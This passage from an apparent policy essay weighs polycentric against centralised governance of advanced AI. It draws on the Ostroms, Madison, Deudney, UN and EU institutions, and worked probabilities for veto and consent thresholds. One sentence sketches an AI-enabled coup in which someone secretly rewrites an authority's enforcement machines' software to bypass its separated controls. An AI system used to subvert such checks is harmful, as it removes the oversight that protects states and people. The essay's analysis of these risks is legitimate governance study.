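This has happened before in cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way for people to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret without a leak until 1997. Britain's lead still lasted only about four years, because three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method in 1977.

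AI could make that interval much shorter. If five outside groups each have a 5% chance per month of repeating a discovery, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. Even a public warning can help them by revealing that there is something to find.

A delay can still be useful. Keeping a way to break encryption secret gives companies and governments time to replace the weak encryption before attackers learn the method, although replacing it everywhere usually takes years. Better methods for training AI are harder to deal with, because there is no flaw to repair. Outsiders who learn them can build more capable systems with the chips they already own. A chip club would then have to tighten its limits on hardware or persuade the outsiders to join.

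## Governance by many overlapping centres

Once outsiders can repeat a club's discoveries, several groups will be making decisions about powerful AI, even if the club objects. Some political scientists think that many independent decision-makers can manage a shared problem without a single authority above them. The idea comes from a mid-twentieth-century dispute about American cities. Reformers complained that metropolitan areas were chaotic, with dozens of overlapping towns, counties and water districts, and wanted to merge each area under one government. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in 1961 that such an area might work well as a polycentric system, one with "many centers of decision making" that are formally independent.

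McGinnis would leave order out of the definition of polycentricity, because the centres might cooperate or might just get in each other's way.

In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) admitted that the 1961 paper had neglected the rules that the centres share. Following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, he described a polycentric order as one whose parts act independently but adjust to each other within a general system of rules. In such an order, no single office has a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, a later overview of the concept, also require an overarching set of rules.

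Anarchy has independent centres but no such rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines fragmentation as a patchwork of international bodies that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. A patchwork becomes polycentric only if its bodies take account of each other. Federalism is one kind of polycentric system, in which a constitution divides powers between levels of government. Other kinds don't need clearly separated levels, and their centres can include companies, courts and professional bodies.

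### How independent centres can produce order

Suppose a British testing institute finds that an AI model helps hackers break into hospital computers. An insurer raises premiums for hospitals that use the model, a German regulator asks the developer to explain, and a rival advertises a safer product. The developer fixes the model, although nobody with authority over all of them told it to. Michael Polanyi thought markets and courts worked through this kind of mutual adjustment. A single authority could order the same repair, but Vincent Ostrom argued that central decision-makers become overloaded and that their subordinates distort reports to please them.

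Overlapping centres can catch each other's mistakes. If the British institute misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, and a Japanese one does too, both miss it only 4% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If they run identical tests, they might both miss it 20% of the time.

Separate centres can also keep a mistake from spreading. In an example published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, each change in fishing policy has a one in ten chance of failing. With a single authority, one change in ten fails along the whole coast. If three independent authorities each regulate a part of it, the chance that all three fail together is one in a thousand. (The published figure of one in a hundred is correct for two authorities.)

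Centres can also learn from each other's experiments. Germany's generous payments for solar power from 2000 helped create a mass market for panels, and Chinese manufacturers then made them far cheaper. Countries that had never agreed to a solar policy could copy what worked.

All this depends on ground rules. The insurer needs courts that enforce its contracts, and the testing institute must be free to publish its results even if the developer objects.

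*Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (Gaus 2012) contrasts two views of how a group can be rational. List and Pettit take a constructivist view, in which people design a procedure that gives the group consistent judgments, so the discursive dilemma is very important to them. On an ecological view, which Gaus traces to thinkers such as Friedrich Hayek, people can live together successfully through rules and habits that nobody designed as a whole. The test is how well these rules and habits work in their surroundings, and the group does not need consistent judgments of its own.

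Under the ecological view, each of the three blocs that voted on halting AI would set its own policy, so Bloc A would halt and the other two would continue. This would involve no contradiction, because there would be no group opinion to be inconsistent. But the holdout problem would remain, because Bloc A would slow only itself and not the race.

### Evidence from police, farmers and forests

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, tested the reformers' claims about cities with her colleagues by comparing large and small police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis. Across several measures of performance, they found no case in which a large central department did better. However, in a study of 80 metropolitan areas, efficiency was higher where only a few organizations ran shared services such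 as radio communications and crime laboratories. The best arrangement kept patrols local and centralized some support services.

She and others later studied how people manage resources that anyone nearby can use up. In a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers tended to produce more rice, distribute water more fairly and stay in better repair than those run by the government. The researchers controlled for differences in the environment, but farmers may have organized themselves mainly in places where cooperation was already easy.

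Another comparison covered 163 forests, 76 of them government-owned and legally protected. Foresters' ratings of vegetation density did not differ significantly between the protected forests and the rest. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, groups that did more monitoring had denser forests.

Laboratory experiments show cause and effect more clearly. In one set, eight people each decided how many tokens to invest in a shared resource that paid less if they overused it. The group would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens, whereas game theory predicted that selfish players would invest 64. Players who could not communicate invested even more. Players who could talk face to face often agreed to invest less and kept their promises, although nobody could enforce them. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the maximum after fines.

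Elinor Ostrom looked for rules that all successful communities shared but found none. One survey of cases found 27 different rules about who could use a resource. The successful communities did share some broader features. They had clear boundaries, most users had a say in the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders. A review of more than 100 studies found that about two thirds supported her list.

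### The mixed record on climate

These communities were small and their members could often watch each other, so climate change is a harder test. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole, 2015) describes how slow progress in global negotiations led scholars to look for workable policies below the global level. Cities, states and companies have since set thousands of their own targets, and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own pledge.

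Cheap solar power is a success for this approach, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose from about 33 billion tonnes in 2010 to about 38 billion in 2025. They might have risen faster without the local efforts, though nobody can test this.

In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) asked whether having many centres would cause problems such as inconsistent policies, free riding, and factories moving to places with weaker rules. Inconsistency has been a problem. Cihon and colleagues point out that the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016, nearly three decades after the protocol.

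### What carries over to AI

The leaders of the main AI laboratories deal with each other repeatedly, as did the members of the communities Elinor Ostrom studied. The experiments on communication suggest that regular meetings between these leaders could help even without an enforcer.

But farmers can see when somebody takes too much water from a canal, whereas even METR's staff could not tell exactly how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Low penalties for first offences also make little sense if the first offence could be fatal. Farmers who agree to share water will themselves run short if the agreement fails, but most of the people an AI disaster would harm have no say in what developers agree.

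### Choosing between one body and many

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues used the history of international institutions to identify six considerations for deciding how far to centralize AI governance. These considerations still apply fairly well in 2026.

| Consideration | Favours | Conditions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | one body | A few countries control the chips and the leading developers, so a body with their support could be strong |
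| Efficiency and participation | one body | Poor states and charities struggle to attend many separate meetings |
| Slowness and brittleness | many bodies | Models change in months, while treaties usually take years |
| Breadth against depth | many bodies | Strict rules could drive away the countries that matter most |
| Forum shopping | depends | Washington and Beijing prefer different forums |
| Policy coordination | depends | Bodies can learn from each other, but nobody has to reconcile their rules |

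The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how much power a central body can have. Fear of breaking its rules has led negotiators to leave trade measures out of environmental treaties. But central agreements take longer to negotiate as they grow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The negotiations that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. Centralization also makes many issues depend on one body, so a failure does more damage, and lobbyists have only that body to capture.

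Forum shopping means choosing whichever body is most likely to give you what you want. Rich countries did this when they moved intellectual property negotiations to the WTO over poorer countries' protests. It can also break a deadlock, as when supporters of a landmine ban left the usual disarmament talks and negotiated their own treaty. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but locking in a bad one could be worse.

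They count political power as an advantage of centralization, while premise 4 treats it as the main danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who put competition between developers and the centralization of power among the five most severe AI risks over the next five years. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts still gave the centralization of power more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, but competition no longer passed that threshold. This suggests they think such safeguards would work better against competition than against concentrated power, though these estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies.

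### The centres that now exist

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence but does not tell governments what to do, and neither body covers military AI.

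In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed another centre, a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasized cooperation and access for developing countries more than limits on what anyone may build.

Several countries have institutes that test advanced models. Britain founded the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A network launched in 2024 connects the institutes of nine countries and the European Union, but not China's. The institutes have technical expertise that most UN bodies lack, but the British one relies largely on developers' cooperation and cannot ban a model.

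The European Union has the most legal power of these centres. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Act also does much less to constrain models that a company keeps for its own research, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with such a model.

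Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether such bodies conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. The network of institutes is a clear example of coordination. Countries also conflict to some extent over the UN's role, since the United States voted against the UN panel while China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI. The largest gap is that none of these centres sets a worldwide limit on training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, which is ten times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training. The present arrangement is therefore a patchwork with some polycentric parts.

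### Spreading power among four kinds of actor

The centres can include more than states and international bodies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing power among people, the state, enterprises and AI itself. It counts some AI systems as actors because others have to respond to what the systems do, as when a bank's software freezes an account. It does not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal rights.

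Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a distributed layer and a central one. In the distributed layer, communities could block local deployment of an AI system, public and open-source projects would compete with private ones, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless renewed. In the central layer, independent bodies could demand evidence from developers, and the law would bar AI from deciding matters such as criminal sentences. Tasks would move between the layers as conditions change, including temporary centralization when AI advances fast enough to threaten everyone.

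The weakest part of the proposal is its treatment of AI as a fourth power alongside people, governments and companies. Courts check governments by overturning unlawful decisions, but the proposal's examples of AI checking the state include outpacing regulation and spreading misinformation, which are not worth preserving. If AI systems obeyed their operators, as intent alignment assumes, a company's AI would add to the company's power rather than check it. Dividing power among the other three still makes sense. But the plan assumes liberal democracies, so it offers little guidance on sharing power with China.

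### Resilience as a substitute for control

People would need less central control of AI if they could withstand more of its misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on keeping AI away from every dangerous person.

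Suppose ten groups each have a 1% chance per year of using AI to attempt a catastrophic attack, and each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 4.9% a year. If better defences cut the success rate to 5%, the annual chance falls to about 0.5%. Stopping nine out of ten attempts in advance would have the same effect, but would probably require far more surveillance.

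Resilience is well suited to governance by many centres because each can start work without the others' permission. A hospital can keep backups of its records, and a city can clean the air in its schools to slow the spread of disease. If one city neglects this, its neighbours still have some protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours such measures over government restrictions on what companies can release. But politicians get little credit for preventing an epidemic, and the paper acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for these measures.

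Backups and clean air would not help much against a superintelligence that could disarm every army. The case for resilience is therefore strongest if the main danger from AI remains what people do with it.

### When one failure is enough

The fishing example also shows where many centres do badly. Three independent authorities reduce the chance that the whole coast fails together from 10% to 0.1%. But they raise the chance that at least one part fails from 10% to about 27%, and ten authorities would raise it to 65%. This is a good trade for fish, because the healthy parts can feed people while the others recover, but it would be a terrible one if each authority regulated AI that could kill everyone, because a single authority's failure could be enough to do so.

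The other difficulty is speed, because centres adjust to each other by noticing a problem, trying solutions and copying the ones that work, which takes time. Governments had decades to notice that HFCs were warming the planet. During an intelligence explosion, a new generation of AI might arrive before regulators had finished studying the previous one.

Defenders of polycentric governance can answer that overlapping authorities don't have to work like the separate fisheries. If a developer could train a dangerous model with permission from any one of three authorities, and each independently wrongly approved 10% of such models, about 27% would get through. If the developer needed permission from all three, only 0.1% would. Requiring all three approvals would also block about 27% of safe models if each authority independently wrongly rejected 10% of them. A state could also still let its developers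 ignore the other two authorities.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organizations change more slowly than AI's capabilities improve, which delays AI's effects on society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar point, citing a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make hospitals cautious and give regulators time to learn. But an attacker does not need a hospital's approval, and a laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends.

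Polycentric governance can include some central rules. Vincent Ostrom allowed that a mainly polycentric system could have parts with a single centre. Elinor Ostrom called a global climate regime "a necessity", and valued local action partly because it would start cutting emissions and push international bodies to do their part. Many centres could decide how schools, hospitals and companies use AI, while a common limit covered the few systems that could endanger everyone.

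### Shared rules and who upholds them

To keep AI within safe limits, the centres would need to agree on rules for at least the most dangerous kinds of training, on reporting serious incidents, and on a way to settle disputes and revise the rules. They would also need an emergency rule that could take effect before they all met. For example, five testing institutes could agree that if any two of them reported a grave danger from a model, all their governments would suspend it for a month.

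Requiring reports from two institutes would protect against false alarms. If each of five institutes had a 5% chance per year of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%, but the chance of at least two institutes raising one in the same year would be about 2%. If each had an 80% chance of recognizing a real danger, at least two would recognize it more than 99% of the time. The institutes would have to use different methods, because shared blind spots would make these figures far too optimistic.

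Vincent Ostrom stressed that rules do not enforce themselves. He thought that in a polycentric system the centres had to enforce the rules against each other, because a specialized enforcer would be above them. For AI, chip suppliers could refuse to serve a developer that ignored a suspension, data centres could stop running its model, and governments could close their markets to it. The developer could appeal to a court or arbitration panel that none of them controlled.

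This would work well against most companies and many states, but much less well against the United States or China, which could supply their own developers and absorb the loss of foreign trade. The other centres could penalise violations, but the common limit would hold worldwide only while both powers chose to comply.

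## Dividing power inside one global authority

An authority strong enough to hold both the United States and China to a limit on AI would itself need limits. Constitutionalists, who reject premise 4, think its founders could limit it by dividing its power.

Suppose the authority's job is to license the largest training runs and shut down unlicensed ones. The founders would have four main tools for restraining it:

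- Limited tasks: the authority may deal only with training runs.
- Separated branches: an assembly sets the limits, an inspectorate looks for violations, and a court settles disputes.
- Federal levels: national governments keep their own laws, police and courts, and the authority handles only what they cannot handle separately.
- Multiple consents: a drastic step, such as seizing a data centre, needs the approval of several bodies.

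A divided authority could still be a singleton. Bostrom requires a singleton to be able to prevent internal threats to its supremacy, but a court that overrules the authority's inspectors is part of the authority and does not threaten its supremacy. The authority as a whole would be supreme over states even though no branch was supreme over the others.

Dividing power need not make decisions incoherent either. If several bodies have to approve the same text, the authority has only one policy at a time. Incoherence is more likely when different bodies control connected decisions. American law assigns work to federal agencies, but many of them have to stop if Congress and the president cannot agree on a spending law. In autumn 2025, such a disagreement closed much of the government for 43 days. An AI authority could avoid this problem with a default rule, such as continuing inspections on last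 year's budget until the bodies agree on a new one.

### Madison's case for rival branches

Written limits do little by themselves, because officials can ignore them. In *The Federalist 51*, an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison (1788) argued that each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and that its members should have personal motives to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He therefore wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing or paying the members of the others. In a global authority, inspectors who cared about their reputations would have a motive to expose an assembly that was hiding a violation, but they might keep quiet if the assembly could dismiss them.

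Madison allowed an exception for judges because their job needs special qualifications and permanent tenure soon frees them from feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. Scientists who assess AI models would raise a similar problem, because somebody competent has to choose them. A single long term would make them less dependent on that person.

James Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it in two. In an AI authority, the strongest branch would probably be whichever one ran the enforcement systems, so dividing control of those systems would matter more than dividing the legislature.

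Madison also thought a large republic would protect minorities better than a small one, because a majority made up of many interests and sects could seldom agree on an unjust aim. By this reasoning, a world republic might be safer than a national one. Even India and China, which together could outvote many smaller countries, disagree about so much that they would rarely vote as a bloc. The argument is weaker if people divide along a single line, for example between the few countries with leading AI companies and the rest.

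The alternative was to protect minorities through a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king. Madison thought this precarious, since the king might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. The same objection applies to using a superintelligent machine as a neutral referee between the branches.

### The early United States as a model

The political scientist Daniel Deudney coined the word "negarchy" for an order of mutual restraint that is neither anarchy nor hierarchy. His example in *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney 1995) is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The Union had no monopoly of legitimate violence, so it was not a real state, but its members had too little autonomy to form a system of independent states.

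Most of the country's armed men belonged to state militias. In *The Federalist 46*, Madison estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, while the militia would number nearly half a million. The federal government could tax people and punish them for breaking its laws, but it could not have conquered the states if they had united against it.

This system ended in the Civil War. For decades, politicians had kept a rough balance by admitting slave and free states in pairs. Deudney notes that admitting two free states in a row, Minnesota and Oregon, made the South's position seem irrecoverable unless it could expand into the Caribbean. Eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861. The regular army had only about 16,000 soldiers, so President Lincoln called on the states for militia, and four of the eleven seceded after that call. More than 600,000 people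 died, and the central government emerged much stronger. When members of an order keep their own forces, they can end up at war with each other, and the winner may then impose the hierarchy that the founders wanted to avoid.

Defenders can reply that the Union held together for more than seventy years, which might be long enough for people to learn how to build advanced AI safely. But a global authority would start with disagreements at least as deep, and a war between states able to build superintelligence could be far worse.

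The Union's restraints also protected governments better than people. Enslaved people made up more than a sixth of the population when the Constitution took effect, and limits on federal power made slaveholders more secure. Similarly, an authority that could not interfere in its members' internal affairs would leave each government free to use permitted AI against its own people.

### How many bodies should have to agree

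Requiring several bodies to consent prevents some abuses but also blocks some necessary actions. Suppose, for illustration, that five bodies vote on drastic steps: an assembly of states, a chamber weighted by population, a scientific board, a court, and a council of countries that make chips. Each body independently has a 0.1 probability of approving an abusive proposal, such as closing a political opponent's data centre on false evidence, and a 0.2 probability of refusing a necessary one.

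| Consents required | Abuse passes | Needed action blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Suppose each of five bodies independently has a 90% chance of refusing an abuse and an 80% chance of approving a needed action. If any one body can authorize an action, an abuse is blocked only when all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. If all five must consent, a needed action passes with a probability of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%.

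Requiring three consents is best if both kinds of proposal are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but often they are not. Two consents might be enough to suspend a training run for a month, because the authority can reverse a suspension. Four might be better for giving the authority a new task, because a delay would usually do less harm than giving lasting power to the wrong people.

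The table covers a single vote. Someone who proposed a new abuse every year for fifty years would have about a 35% chance of getting at least one approved under a three-consent rule.

### When the bodies fail together

If all five bodies always followed the same AI model's advice, they would in effect be one body. They would approve 10% of abusive actions and block 20% of needed ones, whatever the threshold.

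Suppose instead that the bodies followed the shared model on half of all proposals and judged the rest independently. Under a three-consent rule, abuse would pass 5.4% of the time, and the bodies would block 13% of needed actions. If all five had to consent, abuse would still pass 5.0% of the time, and they would block 44% of needed actions. Extra consents therefore do little to prevent shared mistakes. The authority could do more by giving the bodies models from different developers and having people check some cases without AI. Models trained on similar data might still make the same mistakes, so the authority would have to test them on planted cases with known answers.

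A higher threshold does help when several bodies secretly share a patron, as long as the patron does not control all of them. If one government secretly controlled three of the five bodies and had a 0.1 probability of wanting a given abuse, a three-consent rule would let the abuse through 10% of the time instead of 0.9%. Under a four-consent rule, the government would also need the consent of one of the two independent bodies, which would reduce the figure to 1.9%.

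Independent bodies can also become less independent over time. The US Senate began partly as an assembly of the states' representatives, but Deudney notes that parties organized across state lines weakened this role. Senators then had a reason to protect a president of their own party, whereas Madison had counted on rivalry between the branches.

Something similar has happened in the UN Security Council. China cast 15 vetoes from 2007 to 2025, and Russia joined it every time, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The five permanent members therefore do not make five independent judgments, although China and Russia do not act as one, since China has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone.

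### Three real voting rules

International bodies set their thresholds in very different ways.

| Body | Needed to approve | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| EU Council, most laws | 15 of 27 states, with 65% of the EU's population | four states with more than 35% of the population |
| IMF, some major decisions | 85% of votes, weighted largely by economic strength | the United States |
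| UN Security Council, substantive decisions | nine of 15 members, with no permanent member against | any permanent member |

The EU Council passes about 80% of EU legislation under its double-majority rule, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. The rule protects small countries by counting states and large ones by counting people. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's population, but they cannot block a law without a fourth state.

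A global version of the EU's qualified majority rule would require the support of 107 of 193 states, with 65% of the world's people. India, China and Indonesia together would have enough people to block a decision, but they would also need a fourth state. The United States, with far fewer people than India or China, would have no special protection and would probably refuse to join. The EU itself still requires unanimity on sensitive matters such as taxation and most foreign policy.

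The United States has 16.49% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. A rule that decisions need 85% of the votes therefore gives the United States a veto, even though the rule doesn't mention it. High thresholds also make action much harder. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) considers every possible combination of the IMF's 191 members. About half of these combinations could pass a decision at a 50% threshold, but only 26% could at 58%, and 20% at 60%.

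Petróczy also measured how often each member's departure would turn a winning combination into a losing one. By this measure, the United States has 23% of the power at a 50% threshold but only 2.9% at 85%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, because almost every winning combination then needs all the large members. The measure does not reflect that the United States is still the only member that can block a decision by itself.

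The IMF also uses different voting thresholds for different decisions. Suspending a member's voting rights requires 70% of the votes and expelling the member requires 85%, so the United States alone can block an expulsion but not a suspension. An AI authority could likewise make it easier to suspend a state's licences than to expel the state.

The great powers insisted on the Security Council veto in 1945 as a condition of creating the UN. At the founding conference, the US senator Tom Connally told opponents of the veto that they could go home and report that they had defeated it, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 320 vetoes by the permanent members, including 156 by the Soviet Union or Russia and 94 by the United States. The United States and China would probably demand a similar veto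 over an AI authority, which then could not act against the two states it most needed to restrain.

### Why veto holders slow change

The theorems on judgment aggregation link some kinds of coherence to vetoes, but vetoes can also make policy harder to change. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that adding a veto holder never makes a policy easier to change, and that how much harder it becomes depends on how far the new veto holder's aims are from those of the others.

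Suppose three bodies each have a veto over the limit on training runs. They want limits of 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the present limit is 10<sup>24</sup>. The strictest body vetoes any increase and the most permissive vetoes any decrease, so the limit stays at 10<sup>24</sup>. A fourth body that wanted 10<sup>24</sup> would make no difference, because its preferred limit lies between the two extremes. A body that wanted 10<sup>26</sup> would widen the range of limits that nobody could change.

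Deadlock is especially dangerous when technology keeps improving. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, and each body lowers its preferred limit to match. It would take about two years for the most permissive body to want a limit below 10<sup>24</sup>. By then, developers within the limit could build systems that once needed ten times as much computation, even though nobody had voted to loosen the rule. The founders could avoid this by writing an automatic yearly reduction into the rule. The vetoes would then keep a falling limit in place.

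Tsebelis also argued that having many veto holders gives officials and judges more discretion, because divided lawmakers cannot overrule them. If an AI authority's technical office interpreted "training run" narrowly, any veto holder that liked the interpretation could block attempts to overrule it. Vetoes meant to restrain power could therefore shift it to the experts or AI systems that interpret the rules.

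Veto holders can protect their own vetoes too. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members. Amending the IMF's Articles of Agreement requires three-fifths of its members, with 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. Almost every IMF member approved new voting shares in 2010, but the US Congress held them up for five years. The United States could also block a second round of changes based on the 2010 formula. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* cites reports that applying the formula again would reduce the US share by about 2.5 percentage points and end its veto.

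### Whether limits can bind the strongest

An authority able to disarm everyone could ignore its court, cancel its elections and keep its powers after they expired. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a sovereign can be limited only by a greater power, which is then the real sovereign. John Locke, who wanted limited government, thought it was worse to be exposed to the arbitrary power of one man commanding 100,000 than to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. The comparison is less clear if each of the 100,000 could use AI to start a pandemic.

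One reply to Hobbes is that the branches of an authority can restrain one another without any branch being greater than the rest. One branch could hold the authority's enforcement machines, another the codes that activate them, and a third the money to run them. But this works only while these powers stay separate. Someone who could secretly rewrite the machines' software might no longer need the codes, which is one way an AI-enabled coup could happen.

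Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, recounts that advocates of a world state in the early nuclear age proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. Some wanted a minimal state with only a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but even that state could have threatened every city on Earth.

Deudney would avoid creating such a body. States would dismantle their deployed nuclear weapons but keep the means to rebuild them at heavily protected sites. These sites would be alike in every member state, and members could monitor one another's. More than one authority would have to agree before anyone could use a weapon. No international body would have more than a residual capacity for violence, and members could withdraw. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), Deudney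 argued that a world government of this kind need not be a world state.

Applied to AI, this would mean that members kept physical control of their chips and armed forces, and could withhold both from an authority that exceeded its powers. But the same control would also let them resist an authority acting legitimately. Ideally, a large group of members could resist the authority but no single member could. That requires members of roughly similar strength, and the United States has far more computing power than any other country.

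Nuclear weapons spread the power to resist the authority a little more widely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nobody can force states such as Russia, Pakistan and Israel to give theirs up. But this protection would disappear if the authority had AI that could disarm those states. So any ban on such AI would have to cover the authority too, and members would need to be able to inspect its computers.

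Another safeguard is to put an expiry date on the authority's mandate, as Forethought's design does for its interim arrangements. Opponents would then only have to refuse renewal. But an expiry date does not stop a ruler who controls the army. The French constitution of 1848 barred President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte from serving two terms in a row. In July 1851 a proposal to revise it won a majority in the assembly, but not the three quarters required. That December he used the army to dissolve the assembly, and a year later he became emperor. Expiry would be a stronger limit if the authority's machines stopped working unless members renewed their codes.

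Expiry could also end a good authority by mistake. If three of the five bodies had to approve each renewal, and each independently had a 0.2 probability of wrongly refusing, the authority would have about a 30% chance of lapsing at one of its first six renewals. The founders could reduce the damage by letting only the authority's coercive powers expire, while each state's duty not to train dangerous models continued.

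Finally, enforcement could stay with states. Deudney suggests that they make parallel changes to their constitutions, hold leaders personally liable under criminal law, and set up courts with universal jurisdiction. For AI, the authority could declare a violation and leave national police to act on it. Police could then refuse abusive orders, but also proper ones. In 1786, Massachusetts militiamen refused to suppress a rebellion by indebted farmers, which increased support for a stronger federal government.

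The EU already relies on its members to carry out its laws. In June 2024 its highest court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for disobeying a ruling on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the European Commission began deducting the fines from Hungary's EU funds. These deductions gave the EU some leverage without an army, but the United States and China would not depend on an AI authority for money.

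Craig (2018) argues in *Solving the nuclear dilemma* that Deudney's order also faces a political obstacle, because it would amount to a Pax Americana, which illiberal nuclear powers would reject. Parallel constitutional changes in the United States and China would be especially hard to trust, because Chinese courts cannot overrule the Communist Party. American leaders could reasonably fear that the new rules would bind their president more tightly than China's, while Chinese leaders could see the rules as a demand to adopt a liberal constitution.

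A global authority that its members could jointly defeat would not be a singleton in the narrow sense. It could still make coherent decisions and enforce them against most states without giving anyone in it unchecked power, but it might have to bargain with the strongest states. If members wanted an authority that could overrule even them, they would have to build restraints into its machines before it gained that power, because they could not force it to accept any afterwards.
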